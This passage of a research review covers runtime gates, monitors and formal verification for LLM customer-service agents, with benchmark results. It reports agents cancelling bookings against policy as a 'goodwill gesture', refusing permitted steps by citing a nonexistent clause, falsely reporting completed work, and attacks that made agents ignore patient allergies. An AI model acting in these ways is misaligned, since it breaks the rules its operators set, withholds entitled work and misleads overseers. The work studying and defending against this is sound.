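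With two bookings, this machine would accept a confirmation for booking A as permission to cancel booking B. To track both with states alone, it would need four: neither confirmed, only A, only B, and both. For the 2,000 reservations in the airline benchmark, it would need $2^{2000}$ states, a number with 603 digits. (The earlier figure of 8,000 states allowed only one booking to be in progress at a time.)

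Schneider, too, keeps such data in variables beside the states. Here the variable is $P$, the set of bookings with an unused confirmation.

```
P = {}                                    # no confirmations yet

confirm(b)                ->  add b to P
cancel(b), if b is in P   ->  remove b from P
any other call            ->  leave P unchanged
```

No line covers cancelling a booking outside $P$, so the gate blocks it. The same few lines work for any number of bookings.

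| Sequence | Event | $P$ before | Result | $P$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | confirm(A) | empty | accepted | {A} |
| Good | cancel(A) | {A} | runs | empty |
| Bad | confirm(A) | empty | accepted | {A} |
| Bad | cancel(B) | {A} | refused | {A} |

As with the rule against `git push`, the machine works only if it recognises every call that has the forbidden effect. If a tool for changing bookings could also set a booking's status to cancelled, the gate would treat a call that did so as "any other call" and let it through.

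### How conditions multiply

Storing data separately keeps the machine short, but anyone who wants to check it must still consider the combinations of data it may encounter. The airline cancellation depends on about ten yes-or-no conditions: whether the runtime has identified the customer, found the booking and recorded a reason; whether the customer has flown, booked within 24 hours, bought business class or bought insurance; whether the airline cancelled the flight; whether the insurance covers the reason; and whether the customer has confirmed. If each can vary independently, there are

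$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

combinations. The airline machine has nine control states, which brings the total to 9,216. Each further condition doubles it, and 20 conditions would give more than a million combinations before counting the control states. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

Giving each rule its own machine can reduce the number of states. Schneider shows that several monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules. Ten rules that each need one yes-or-no memory can run as ten machines with two states each, or 20 states in total, and a developer can read each machine on its own. Another solution is to describe many combinations with one formula, such as $h \le 24$, which covers every booking from the past day without listing each one.

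### Checking every path before the first call

A gate examines one proposed call at a time, but *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas to check a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the work. Each edge has a guard and performs at most one action, usually a tool call. The plan ends in an accepting state when the task is complete, or in a halting state when the agent cannot safely continue.

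One of their examples is a plan for cancelling a booking, shown here in simplified form:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(booking)         -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, now)   -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                     -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                        -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(booking, reason)     -> DONE
```

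Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program that proves statements about code. For each state $s$, it builds a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. Each guard on the way to $s$ adds a condition. Each tool has a contract that states what the tool requires and what it returns, and each tool call adds the contract's conditions on the result. If several edges lead to the same state, the formula joins their conditions with "or". Dafny then checks several properties.

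**Reachability.** $\Sigma(s)$ must be satisfiable for every state before the end, meaning at least one set of values can lead there. If a plan puts a state behind both guards `hrs <= 24` and `hrs > 48`, no booking can reach it, and the developer has probably made a mistake.

**No dead ends.** At least one guard must be true for every possible set of values:

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n).$$

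The cancellation plan passes because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or more than 24 hours old. If the guards were `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent stuck.

**Compliance on every path.** For this check, Soteria adds a log of the tool calls along each path, with their order, arguments and results. At every final state, the log must satisfy all the policy's rules. He and colleagues write the airline's rule about flown flights as

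$$\forall c : \text{Cancel-Resv}\;\; \exists c' : \text{No-Flown}.\;\; c' \prec c \,\land\, c'.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid} \,\land\, c'.r = \text{true}.$$

Every cancellation $c$ needs an earlier call $c'$ to the tool No-Flown for the same reservation, and that call must have shown that the customer has flown no part of the trip.

The cancellation plan breaks this rule. On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no call to No-Flown, so there is no $c'$. The path to NOT_PERMITTED passes because it contains no cancellation. Dafny reports the error, and the language model gets the failed rule and rewrites the plan to call No-Flown right after the lookup.

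Ordinary testing could easily miss this error. The short plan gives a wrong result only if the customer booked in the past 24 hours and has already flown, which few test cases would include. A longer version of the plan also allows cancellations for business-class tickets and for insured customers with a health or weather reason. The missing check would matter more often in that version, for example when a customer with a business-class ticket has flown out and wants to cancel the return flight.

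The longer version also lacks a branch for flights that the airline cancelled, although the benchmark's policy lets customers cancel those bookings. Checking the rule about flown flights does not reveal this gap, because a wrongful refusal cancels no booking and so cannot break the rule.

A plan can pass the check for dead ends and still leave the customer without a refund, because a halting state counts as a proper ending. Soteria also rejects plans that contain loops, such as the airline machine's return to *collecting* whenever the customer changes a detail. He and colleagues avoid loops by writing a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The proof then covers only one turn, so the conversation still needs a limit on questions.

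Finally, a correct plan does not ensure that the agent follows it. In Soteria's strict mode, the runtime allows only the calls that the plan permits at the current state, so it refuses even a harmless lookup of a second booking if the plan does not include it. In the flexible mode, the model may depart from the plan while a monitor checks each call against the rules and the log so far. The monitor is also needed when Dafny cannot verify a plan within the permitted number of attempts, because Soteria then continues with the best partly verified plan. In the flexible mode, the safety guarantee therefore comes from the monitor, and the verified plan gives the agent a route to follow after a refusal.

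### Avoiding dead ends during a run

A call can obey every rule when it runs and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose an airline requires its agent to email a receipt after every refund and forbids it to message the customer after closing the case. If the agent issues a refund and closes the case before sending the receipt, it has broken neither rule yet, but it can no longer follow both.

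Anand and colleagues designed MENTOR to detect such moves. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. $\mathbf{G}$ means that something always holds, and $\mathbf{F}$ means that it holds at some point before the end. Their travel manual forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km and requires the agent to complete the booking. For a route from $x$ to $y$, the rules are:

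$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{distance\_small}(x,y) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{booked\_flight}(x,y)\big)$$

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{booked\_train\_ok}(x,y) \lor \text{booked\_flight\_ok}(x,y)\big)$$

The first rule is a safety property, and the second is an obligation that only a successful booking fulfils. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a short distance between Toronto and Montreal does not rule out a flight to Chicago.

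Software then turns the rules into a game between two players, the agent and its environment. The agent picks a tool call, and the environment determines the result. Each position in the game records which requirements remain. Before the agent interacts with a user, an algorithm labels the calls available at each position. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and progressing if it brings the agent closer to fulfilling an obligation.

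With the manual's distance check included, the game develops like this:

| Position | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|
| start | both booking tools; ending the task | distance check |
| the distance is under 500 km | flight booking; ending the task | train booking |
| a booking has failed | ending the task | another permitted booking attempt |
| a booking has succeeded | none of these matter any longer | ending the task |

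In the receipt example, the same method would label closing the case unsafe until the agent has sent the email. Agent-C also looks ahead, but MENTOR's game separates the agent's choices, such as calling the booking tool, from results the agent cannot control, such as whether a seat is available.

The game covers the names of tools but not their arguments, which a separate solver checks before each call. The game can therefore miss some dead ends. For example, the travel manual allows business class only if economy is full and the traveller has an urgent reason. If economy is full and the reason isn't urgent, the agent cannot book either class. The game may still label flight booking as progressing, and the solver would then reject every attempt.

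MENTOR also cannot guarantee that an agent meets its obligations. It blocks the agent from ending the task while an obligation remains open, but only up to a preset number of calls. In one set of tests, the agent could make at most 40 calls, and after 25 it could stop with the booking unfinished. This is Schneider's limit in practice, because if the booking service keeps failing, the runtime eventually has to let the agent stop.

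### Proving that the gate applies its rules correctly

The gate's own code may contain errors. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, address this problem with Lean 4, a programming language in which developers can also write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. Their gate uses three kinds of rules. Permits place a call in a class of allowed actions, requirements add conditions, and forbids exclude calls outright. If $c$ is a proposed call together with the recorded facts and the history, the gate's decision $D(c)$ is

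$$D(c) = \text{allow} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \bigvee_p p(c) \,\land\, \bigwedge_r r(c) \,\land\, \bigwedge_f \neg f(c) \,\land\, \text{ErrorFree}(c).$$

LEANGUARD allows a call only if at least one permit rule applies, every requirement holds, no forbid rule applies, and the gate evaluates all of these without an error. The last condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make with negation. Suppose the record of flown flights is missing and the code treats "the customer has flown" as false. Then "the customer has not flown" becomes true, and the gate allows the cancellation because a record is missing. LEANGUARD instead treats the missing record as an error and refuses the call.

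Rules can also refer to the past. "Once" means that a matching event happened earlier, and "since" means that a condition has held continuously from an earlier event. A developer could use "once" to require an earlier confirmation for the same booking, and keep a separate record of used confirmations so that the agent can't use one twice.

Sankar and colleagues define what these rules mean separately, in temporal logic, and prove that the gate's code always agrees with that definition. The proof covers every policy a developer can write in this language and every possible history, whereas tests could only check particular cases. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so nothing has to be proved during the conversation. The proof eliminates a class of bugs, such as code that reads events in the wrong order or accepts a confirmation for another booking when the rule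 forbids it.

The policies are also short enough for a person to read in full. The policies for τ²-bench's three domains have 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. But the proof does not cover the software that turns database records into facts for the gate, or the step that turns a conversation into a recorded confirmation. By Anderson's standard, both belong to the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny. In the tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

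LEANGUARD can also search for a permitted version of a refused call and prove that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units, the search can reduce a refused payment of 70 to 40. The developer must specify which changes respect the user's wishes, and the proof relies on that specification. In 18 cases from recorded conversations, the search replaced a travel certificate with a card as the payment for a flight change. The policy allows this, but a customer who wanted to use up the certificate might refuse. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so no agent received these suggestions.

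### Wrong rules, false facts and harmful text

A proof shows that a machine follows its written rules, but those rules may not match the policy they are meant to enforce. He et al. corrected several wrongly written rules and added missing ones while reviewing their results. One of their airline rules requires the refund amount to depend on reservation data. This excludes an invented number, but on its own the rule would allow a refund of twice the ticket price, which also depends on the reservation.

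MENTOR uses language models to translate a manual into formal rules. One model writes the rules, another generates test cases, and a third settles disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests does not prove that the rules capture the manual. If the rules and the tests reflect the same misreading of an ambiguous sentence, the tests still pass. Schneider recommends working out what the formal rules imply and trying them on concrete scenarios. For the airline, a person who knows the policy could decide a set of difficult cases by hand, including permitted cancellations, and compare the answers with the gate's.

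A correct rule can also lead to a wrong action if the facts it uses are false. Suppose a customer's flight has departed, but the airline's flight records are an hour out of date. No-Flown would indicate that the customer has not flown, and every system described here would allow the cancellation. Soteria stops if a tool's result contradicts the tool's contract, for example if a cancellation call returns a booking that is still active, but it cannot detect a false result that has the right form. In MENTOR, a language model has to interpret tool results that are ordinary text, which adds another source of error. If the model misreads a distance of 450 km as more than 500 km, the game continues from the wrong position.

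Even when the rules and facts are correct, a permitted call can contain harmful text. A gate can check that an email goes to the right customer and concerns the right booking, but the body may still give false advice about the refund or reveal another customer's address. The agent can also cause harm without calling any tool. Sankar and colleagues tested attacks on customer-service and travel agents in which the reply itself was harmful. These attacks succeeded in 30% of conversations with LEANGUARD, compared with 41% without it. In their medical tests, some attacks made the agent ignore a patient's allergies, which an agent can do just by recommending the wrong medicine in its reply.

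## Is it enough to show the model its state?

A gate needs coded rules, reliable facts and a way to handle refusals. A simpler design keeps the same task record but only adds it to the prompt, so the model can see what is finished, blocked or cancelled. If models acted correctly on that record, developers could leave out the gate. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the task, the model and the test conversations fixed and changing only how the state reached the agent.

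### Four uses of the same state

Each test episode starts with a plan for a purchase, with 5 to 18 steps and a list of prerequisites for some of them. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order. Midway, the user cancels one step, which changes what other steps require, and drops one further prerequisite. Six requests in each episode are there to catch mistakes:

| Request | Number | Correct response |
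|---|---|---|
| a step with unfinished prerequisites | 2 | say what is missing |
| a finished step, with no order to repeat it | 2 | confirm that it is done |
| a status question about the cancelled step | 1 | do not perform it |
| a finished step, with an explicit order to repeat it | 1 | perform it again |

The agent performs a step by writing a line that contains the step's completion code, which appears only in the plan, and a work order number, which is new in every request. A program compares this line with the correct one character by character, so no language model judges the result. An episode is a strict success only if the agent performs every permitted request exactly once, including the ordered repeat, and nothing else, so one mistake in 44 turns fails the episode.

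The four versions differ in what the agent receives.

| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Transcript | the plan and the conversation so far |
| Checklist | the same, plus an accurate status list after every user message |
| Instruction | the transcript, plus one sentence about the requested step, such as that it is done and the agent should not repeat it |
| Gate | the same instruction, plus code that refuses any step the state does not permit |

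In the last two versions, a language model first turns the plan into a state machine. A separate call to the same model, called the matcher, identifies the step that each request refers to.

In one episode, the agent had already completed step s10 under work order #W1941. On turn 20, the user mentioned the step again with a new number, #W7375, but did not order a repeat. The agent repeated the step when it had only the transcript, and also when it had the checklist, which marked s10 as done. With the instruction, it confirmed the earlier work and booked nothing. The gate version also ended correctly, but the agent did not try to repeat the step, so the gate played no part in that result.

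### How much each version helped

Each figure in the table is the share of 128 episodes that were strict successes. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its reasoning before each reply. The 15-step plans have more prerequisites per step than the 10-step plans.

| Model and plan | Transcript | Checklist | Instruction | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
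| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps, reasoning | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 50% | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps, reasoning | 63% | 88% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 32% | 36% | 75% | 97% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B did better with each successive version from transcript to gate, and on the 10-step plans all three differences were statistically significant. With reasoning, none of the three was significant. Most of the change came from the transcript version, which rose from 38% to 80%, while the gate version did not improve.

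Reasoning helped that much only when the plan stated the rule. Zhang and colleagues first ran the tests with a plan that did not say that the agent should perform each step once. On 10 steps, Qwen3-235B then succeeded in 27% of episodes from the transcript without reasoning and 29% with it. (The timing of the test requests also differed between the two sets, which by itself made a small difference in the runs without reasoning.)

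The gate's advantage over the instruction also depends on the scoring. Agents sometimes declined a step and then cited its completion code and work order number anyway. The main scoring counts this as performing the step, while an alternative scoring counts it as a citation. On the 10-step plans without reasoning, the alternative scoring gives 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, so the checklist adds 29 points instead of 17. The gap between instruction and gate is then not significant in any of the Qwen3-235B tests, but it remains wide for Qwen3.6-35B on 15 steps, with 77% for the instruction and 97% for the gate.

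### Why an accurate checklist falls short

To find out why agents repeated finished steps, Zhang and colleagues returned to 248 points in the Qwen3-235B transcripts where the user had mentioned a finished step. They changed one thing at each point and sampled eight new replies.

| Change | Replies that repeated the step |
|---|---|
| none | 21% |
| checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| checklist added to the system prompt | 21% |
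| instruction not to repeat the step, in the user's message | 1% |
| the same instruction in the system prompt | 9% |
| the agent's earlier booking deleted from the transcript | 79% |

The system prompt is the block of general instructions at the start of the conversation. In a separate replay that used only the model's most likely reply, the agent repeated the step 52 times, and in 42 of those cases the reply never mentioned that the step was already done. These replies typically named the step, confirmed that its prerequisites were complete and booked it. The model treated the request as a new order and checked whether the step was allowed, but not whether anyone still needed it.

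The instruction's placement also mattered in full episodes. On the 10-step plans, moving it from the user's message to the system prompt reduced success from 84% to 39% in the instruction version and from 98% to 66% in the gate version. The 98% therefore depended on both the instruction and the gate. When the model ignores the instruction, the gate can refuse the wrong step, but the model may still not take the right one.

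Qwen3.6-35B failed differently. In 58 of its 103 repeats, it first wrote that the step was already done and then wrote the booking line anyway. With real tool calls, the model repeated finished steps in 2% of replies, compared with 47% in the text version of the same test. Its text results therefore overstate how often it would repeat an action in practice.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) provides independent evidence from tests of two small models on a simulated file system. The agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background job occasionally locked or unlocked a file and reported which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work out the current state from the history. At 400 saved points per model, the researchers varied what came just before the agent's next command. The table shows how many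 of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule.

| Before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| an accurate table of locks | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| the model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The accurate table lowered the rate of rule violations per attempt, but it also led both models to attempt more moves, so Qwen3-8B broke the rule more often in total. Qwen3-8B's own reasoning worked much better than the table. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning both updates the state and connects it to the commands the task allows, while a table only provides the state.

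However, old reasoning can mislead the model. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when the note was still in the prompt and in 10 when it was not. Wrong reasoning can also mislead the model. When Qwen3-8B was given reasoning written for an otherwise identical history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but it never did so with its own reasoning. A gate that read the lock directly would have refused all 43 moves.

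### When the gate's information is wrong

A gate relies on its own record, so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of errors in that record. At random moments, they either deleted a prerequisite or changed whether a step was marked as done. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per episode, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. A step wrongly marked as done caused failure in all 12 episodes where it was the only error, while a deleted prerequisite caused failure in none of 16.

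Most of this damage came from agents that followed a false instruction, not from refusals of correct work. The runtime keeps a separate list of accepted bookings, and Zhang and colleagues calculated afterwards that rebuilding the record of finished steps from this list would have corrected 409 of the 417 affected decisions.

The matcher is a second source of error. In the main tests, requests used the same wording as the researchers' templates. When another language model reworded the requests, the two versions that depended on the matcher did much worse. These results are for Qwen3-235B without reasoning, on 64 episodes with 15 steps.

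| Version | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction | 92% | 58% |
| Gate | 100% | 78% |

The matcher still identified the right step for 98% of requests. Nearly all of its errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which it assigned to a neighbouring step. The runtime then told the agent that the step was already done or blocked, and the agent left it out. When the agent had only the transcript, it interpreted the same phrase correctly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the runtime show the user which step it has identified, and ask the user when it cannot identify one.

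Some requests named two permitted steps without saying which one the user wanted. The agent should have asked, but with the gate it booked one of them in 32 of 111 cases, about as often as with only the transcript (31). The gate didn't block these bookings because both steps were permitted.

A gate also cannot make an agent act. Across 1,280 episodes with the gate, Qwen3-235B failed to complete a permitted step 68 times. In 35 cases, the model had misread the plan when it built the state machine, so the runtime wrongly treated the step as blocked. In 17 cases, the agent refused a step it had just been told to perform, nine times citing a "project terminated" clause that did not exist. In the other 16, it wrote the wrong code or number. Simple consistency checks, such as checks for circular prerequisites or for a cancelled step that other steps still required, flagged every episode with a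 wrongly blocked step.

Qwen3-235B falsely reported completed work less often than the other model, in 9 of 27 refused attempts. The same-turn notice eliminated these false reports for Qwen3-235B too, and barely changed either model's success rate.

### Real tools and airline policy

In a further test, the agent had to carry out each step by calling a tool that wrote to a file. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 episodes per version with 10-step plans. They tested both the state-bound gate and the stricter request-bound gate, which also requires the user to have asked for the step.

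| Version | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 52% | 34% |
| Checklist | 58% | 62% |
| Instruction | 88% | 96% |
| State-bound gate | 88% | 98% |
| Request-bound gate | 96% | 98% |

Neither gate blocked any calls from Qwen3-235B, so enforcement did not cause its improvement over the transcript. With Qwen3.6-35B, the state-bound gate allowed 36 premature or unrequested calls because the agent completed the missing prerequisites itself. The request-bound gate allowed none, but the increase from 88% to 96% is not significant with so few episodes.

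Zhang and colleagues then tested the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The agent's model had already turned the written policy into 16 rules. One version showed the agent the relevant facts and rules whenever it looked up or changed a record. Another blocked a rule-breaking call the first time and explained why, but ran it if the agent sent it again. All versions had the full policy in the prompt. The table covers 100 runs per version, with Qwen3-235B as both the agent and the customer.

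| Version | Tasks passed | Rule-breaking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 39% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning the agent could override | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The gate raised the pass rate by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26. The three versions with coded rules are too close to rank by pass rate, so the argument for the gate here depends on the last column. A warning is weaker than the gate because the agent can override it. In one conversation, the customer mentioned a colleague's promise, and the agent cancelled the booking "as a goodwill gesture" even though it acknowledged that the booking did not qualify for cancellation.

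The zero applies only to the 16 coded rules, which do not cover the whole policy. Zhang and colleagues had dropped a check for flown flights from the cancellation rules because the benchmark's own solutions contradicted it. The final rules blocked none of the 49 changes in those solutions. But when the model translated the same policy again, using the format from before these corrections, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49. Developers who generate rules this way need to test each new set against actions they know are correct.

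The gate made no measurable difference for Qwen3.6-35B. The model passed 73% of tasks without the gate and 75.5% with it, in 200 runs each. Only 7 of its 200 runs without the gate included an attempted change that the rules could catch, compared with 24 of 100 for Qwen3-235B. Most of Qwen3.6-35B's mistakes were wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in calls that the policy allowed.

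### Enforcing a judgement about text

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test whether agents remember to do things at the right moment. Over a simulated week of 80 steps, the agent has 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step it reads a short scene, continues its everyday activities and decides whether any task is due. The clock, email and other sources stay hidden until the agent checks them. The score is

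$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of tasks performed when due, $FP$ the number performed when not due, and $FN$ the number of due tasks missed at their step. Liu and Gabriel compared eight agent designs across eight models and found no design that was best for all of them.

Code often cannot tell from recorded facts whether a task is due, because that depends on whether the scene contains the task's cue. Zhang and colleagues tried one gate that refused any task the matcher had not judged due, and another that refused only tasks already done or cancelled. The scores below are percentages averaged over four runs of the same week.

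| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 67 | 63 |
| Checklist | 77 | 72 |
| Instruction | 71 | 72 |
| Gate on the matcher's judgement | 70 | 55 |
| Gate on recorded status | 72 | 66 |

With Qwen3.6-35B, the agent did worse with the judgement-based gate than with the transcript alone. The matcher recognized only 37% of due tasks, and the gate blocked an average of 21.5 choices per run, of which 16.8 were correct. With Qwen3-235B, the main problem was that the matcher marked tasks as due when they were not. The gate relied on the same judgement, so it let the agent perform them.

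The checklist gave the best result for Qwen3-235B and tied for the best result for Qwen3.6-35B. It listed the condition that had to be met before each task. With the checklist, Qwen3-235B performed tasks at the wrong time about once per run instead of eight times. But the checklist did not make the agent check its other sources, so the agent still missed all 15 tasks whose cue appeared only there.

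### What may change with stronger models

The differences in success between the versions are the results least likely to hold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable model in the study, succeeded in all 32 episodes using only the transcript when it reasoned and the plan included an instruction to perform each step once. Without that instruction, it succeeded in 16. Even after 32 successes, the true failure rate could still be up to about 9%, which would be too high for payments. Other evidence suggests that strong models can use the state if they receive it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always respected a withdrawn permission once it was notified of the change.

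A model's size poorly predicts how much a gate will help. In the airline tasks, the coded rules would have caught something in 3% of runs with the small Qwen3.5-9B and 24% with the much larger Qwen3-235B. A developer can measure this rate beforehand by running recorded conversations through the rules without blocking anything.

Stronger models should also make better matchers, so reworded requests may do less harm, and the harm seen in PM-Bench may shrink too. But a false "done" in the recorded state misleads the gate whichever model proposes the action. More obedient agents could even make errors in the recorded state more harmful, because an agent that always obeys will also obey a wrong instruction. Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the instructions not to perform a step, Qwen3-235B followed 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them. A stronger model might notice that a wrong instruction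 contradicts the conversation, but Zhang and colleagues tested damaged records and reworded requests only on Qwen3-235B without reasoning.

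## Do gates prevent the violations they target?

A gate can block every call that breaks its rules and still leave a customer with the wrong booking or no help. Researchers therefore measure how many forbidden actions ran, how many tasks the agent completed, and how many it completed without a violation.

These measures can differ widely. He and colleagues, who built the plan-checking system Soteria, first tested agents that had only the written policy and no gate. GPT-5.4-mini produced these results on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench:

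| | Completed | Not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| At least one violation | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The agent completed 48% of the tasks, but only 34% without breaking a coded rule. In one of the seven tasks it completed with a violation, the agent cancelled two bookings at the customer's request without checking whether the customer had already flown. The benchmark still gave full marks because the final database matched the expected one.

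A gate that enforces the same rules acts only in the 18 runs with a violation, so it does not affect the 17 clean completions. The seven tasks completed with a violation may become clean completions or failures, depending on whether the agent finds a permitted route. Some of the 11 failures may become completions. Apart from chance, violations fall to zero and clean completions cannot fall, but total completions can rise or fall. A rise in total completions is therefore the stronger evidence that a gate helps the agent do its job.

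### Four gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues found such a rise. They ran gpt-4o-mini five times on each of the 50 airline tasks, with gpt-4.1 playing the customer. Without gates, 176 of the 250 runs failed. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. Not all of these failures were policy violations. An agent that books a permitted but wrong flight also leaves a wrong database and no error, and no policy gate would stop it.

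The researchers then added four gates, which blocked cancellations that the policy forbids, baggage changes that used the wrong price or reduced the number of bags, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent had not read.

| Model | Runs per version | Completed without gates | Completed with gates | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
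| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The repetition used new random seeds but the same 50 tasks, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck, but it does not show how the gates would perform on other requests. The agent was also more consistent with gates, succeeding in all five runs on 13 of the 50 tasks, compared with 4 without them.

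The gpt-5.2 result is weaker, because its interval almost includes zero and the researchers did not repeat the test. But gpt-5.2, a much stronger model than gpt-4o-mini, still attempted calls that the gates refused. This happened in 43 of its 250 runs, compared with 83 of 250 for gpt-4o-mini.

If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in the tasks where they refused something. For gpt-4o-mini, this happened in 26 tasks. Completion rose by 19.2 points in those tasks and by 5.0 points in the other 24, where the interval includes zero. Weighted by the number of tasks, the two changes add up to the total:

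$$\tfrac{26}{50} \times 19.2 + \tfrac{24}{50} \times 5.0 \approx 12.4.$$

About 10 points of the 12-point gain came from tasks in which a gate acted, and the rest may be due to chance. The size of the gain also depends on how many tasks are likely to lead the agent to break a rule. On eight tasks selected because they often produced this kind of failure, the gates raised completion by 30 points.

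In one task, a customer lies about when they made a booking to get a forbidden cancellation. With gates, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while no version without gates succeeded more than once in 16. The lie had no effect on the gate because it read the booking time from the database.

Reddy and colleagues left a serious gap by not testing whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well for the other failures. In the airline tests by Zhang and colleagues, showing the agent the relevant facts and rules raised completion almost as much as blocking did, although a few forbidden changes still went through.

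### Which gates helped

Reddy and colleagues also checked individual refusals against the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a refusal as correct if the solution also avoids the call, and as false if the solution makes the call. The table covers the four gates and a fifth, for basic economy tickets, which they tested but left out of the main set. The last column gives the change in completion when they removed one gate from the set of five.

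| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Precision | Change in completion without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 refusals. Its code was deterministic, like the cancellation gate's, so it made the same mistake consistently. A false refusal by the read-before-changing gate does less damage, because the agent can read the record and try again. A gate with the wrong baggage allowance will refuse the correct values on every retry.

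A gate can be precise without improving task completion. The passenger-count gate made no false refusals, yet completion was higher without it. The gate may still be worth having, since it blocked nine changes that are absent from the reference solutions.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounted for almost all of the improvement. It is the only gate whose removal lowered completion, which supports their conclusion, but the drop was only 2 points, compared with a total gain of about 12. The other gates may have blocked some of the same cancellations, for instance when the agent had not read the booking. Differences of a few points could also be noise.

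### Tools that check their own rules

Reddy and colleagues chose the airline tasks because the tools there do not block forbidden changes. As controls, they also tested gates where the tools already reject bad calls.

On eight retail tasks, agents completed the task in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The retail cancellation tool already returns an error if an order is no longer pending, so a gate in front of it can only repeat that check or get it wrong. Most of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

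The other control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use. A gate that checked calls against the tools' definitions blocked no calls in 200 test cases. The completion rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it.

Retail gates can still prevent violations that the tools do not check for. For example, Agent-C requires the agent to identify a customer before opening an order, a rule the lookup tool does not enforce. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, an agent with a different safeguard revealed order details to someone it had not identified. Because reading an order does not change the database, this violation does not lower the benchmark's completion score. A gate that prevents it therefore reduces the number of violations without raising that score.

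### Soteria on three benchmarks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench, and 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that involve files, documents and command-line tools. Each model attempted each task once. With Soteria, no run broke a coded rule, so the last column gives both total and clean completions.

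| Tasks | Model | Violations without a gate | Completed without a gate | Completed cleanly without a gate | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | 48% | 34% | 60% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 52% | 28% | 62% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 58% | 30% | 70% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 25 | 27% | 20% | 35% |
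| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 38% | 34% | 46% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 39% | 32% | 56% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 54% | 46% | 90% |
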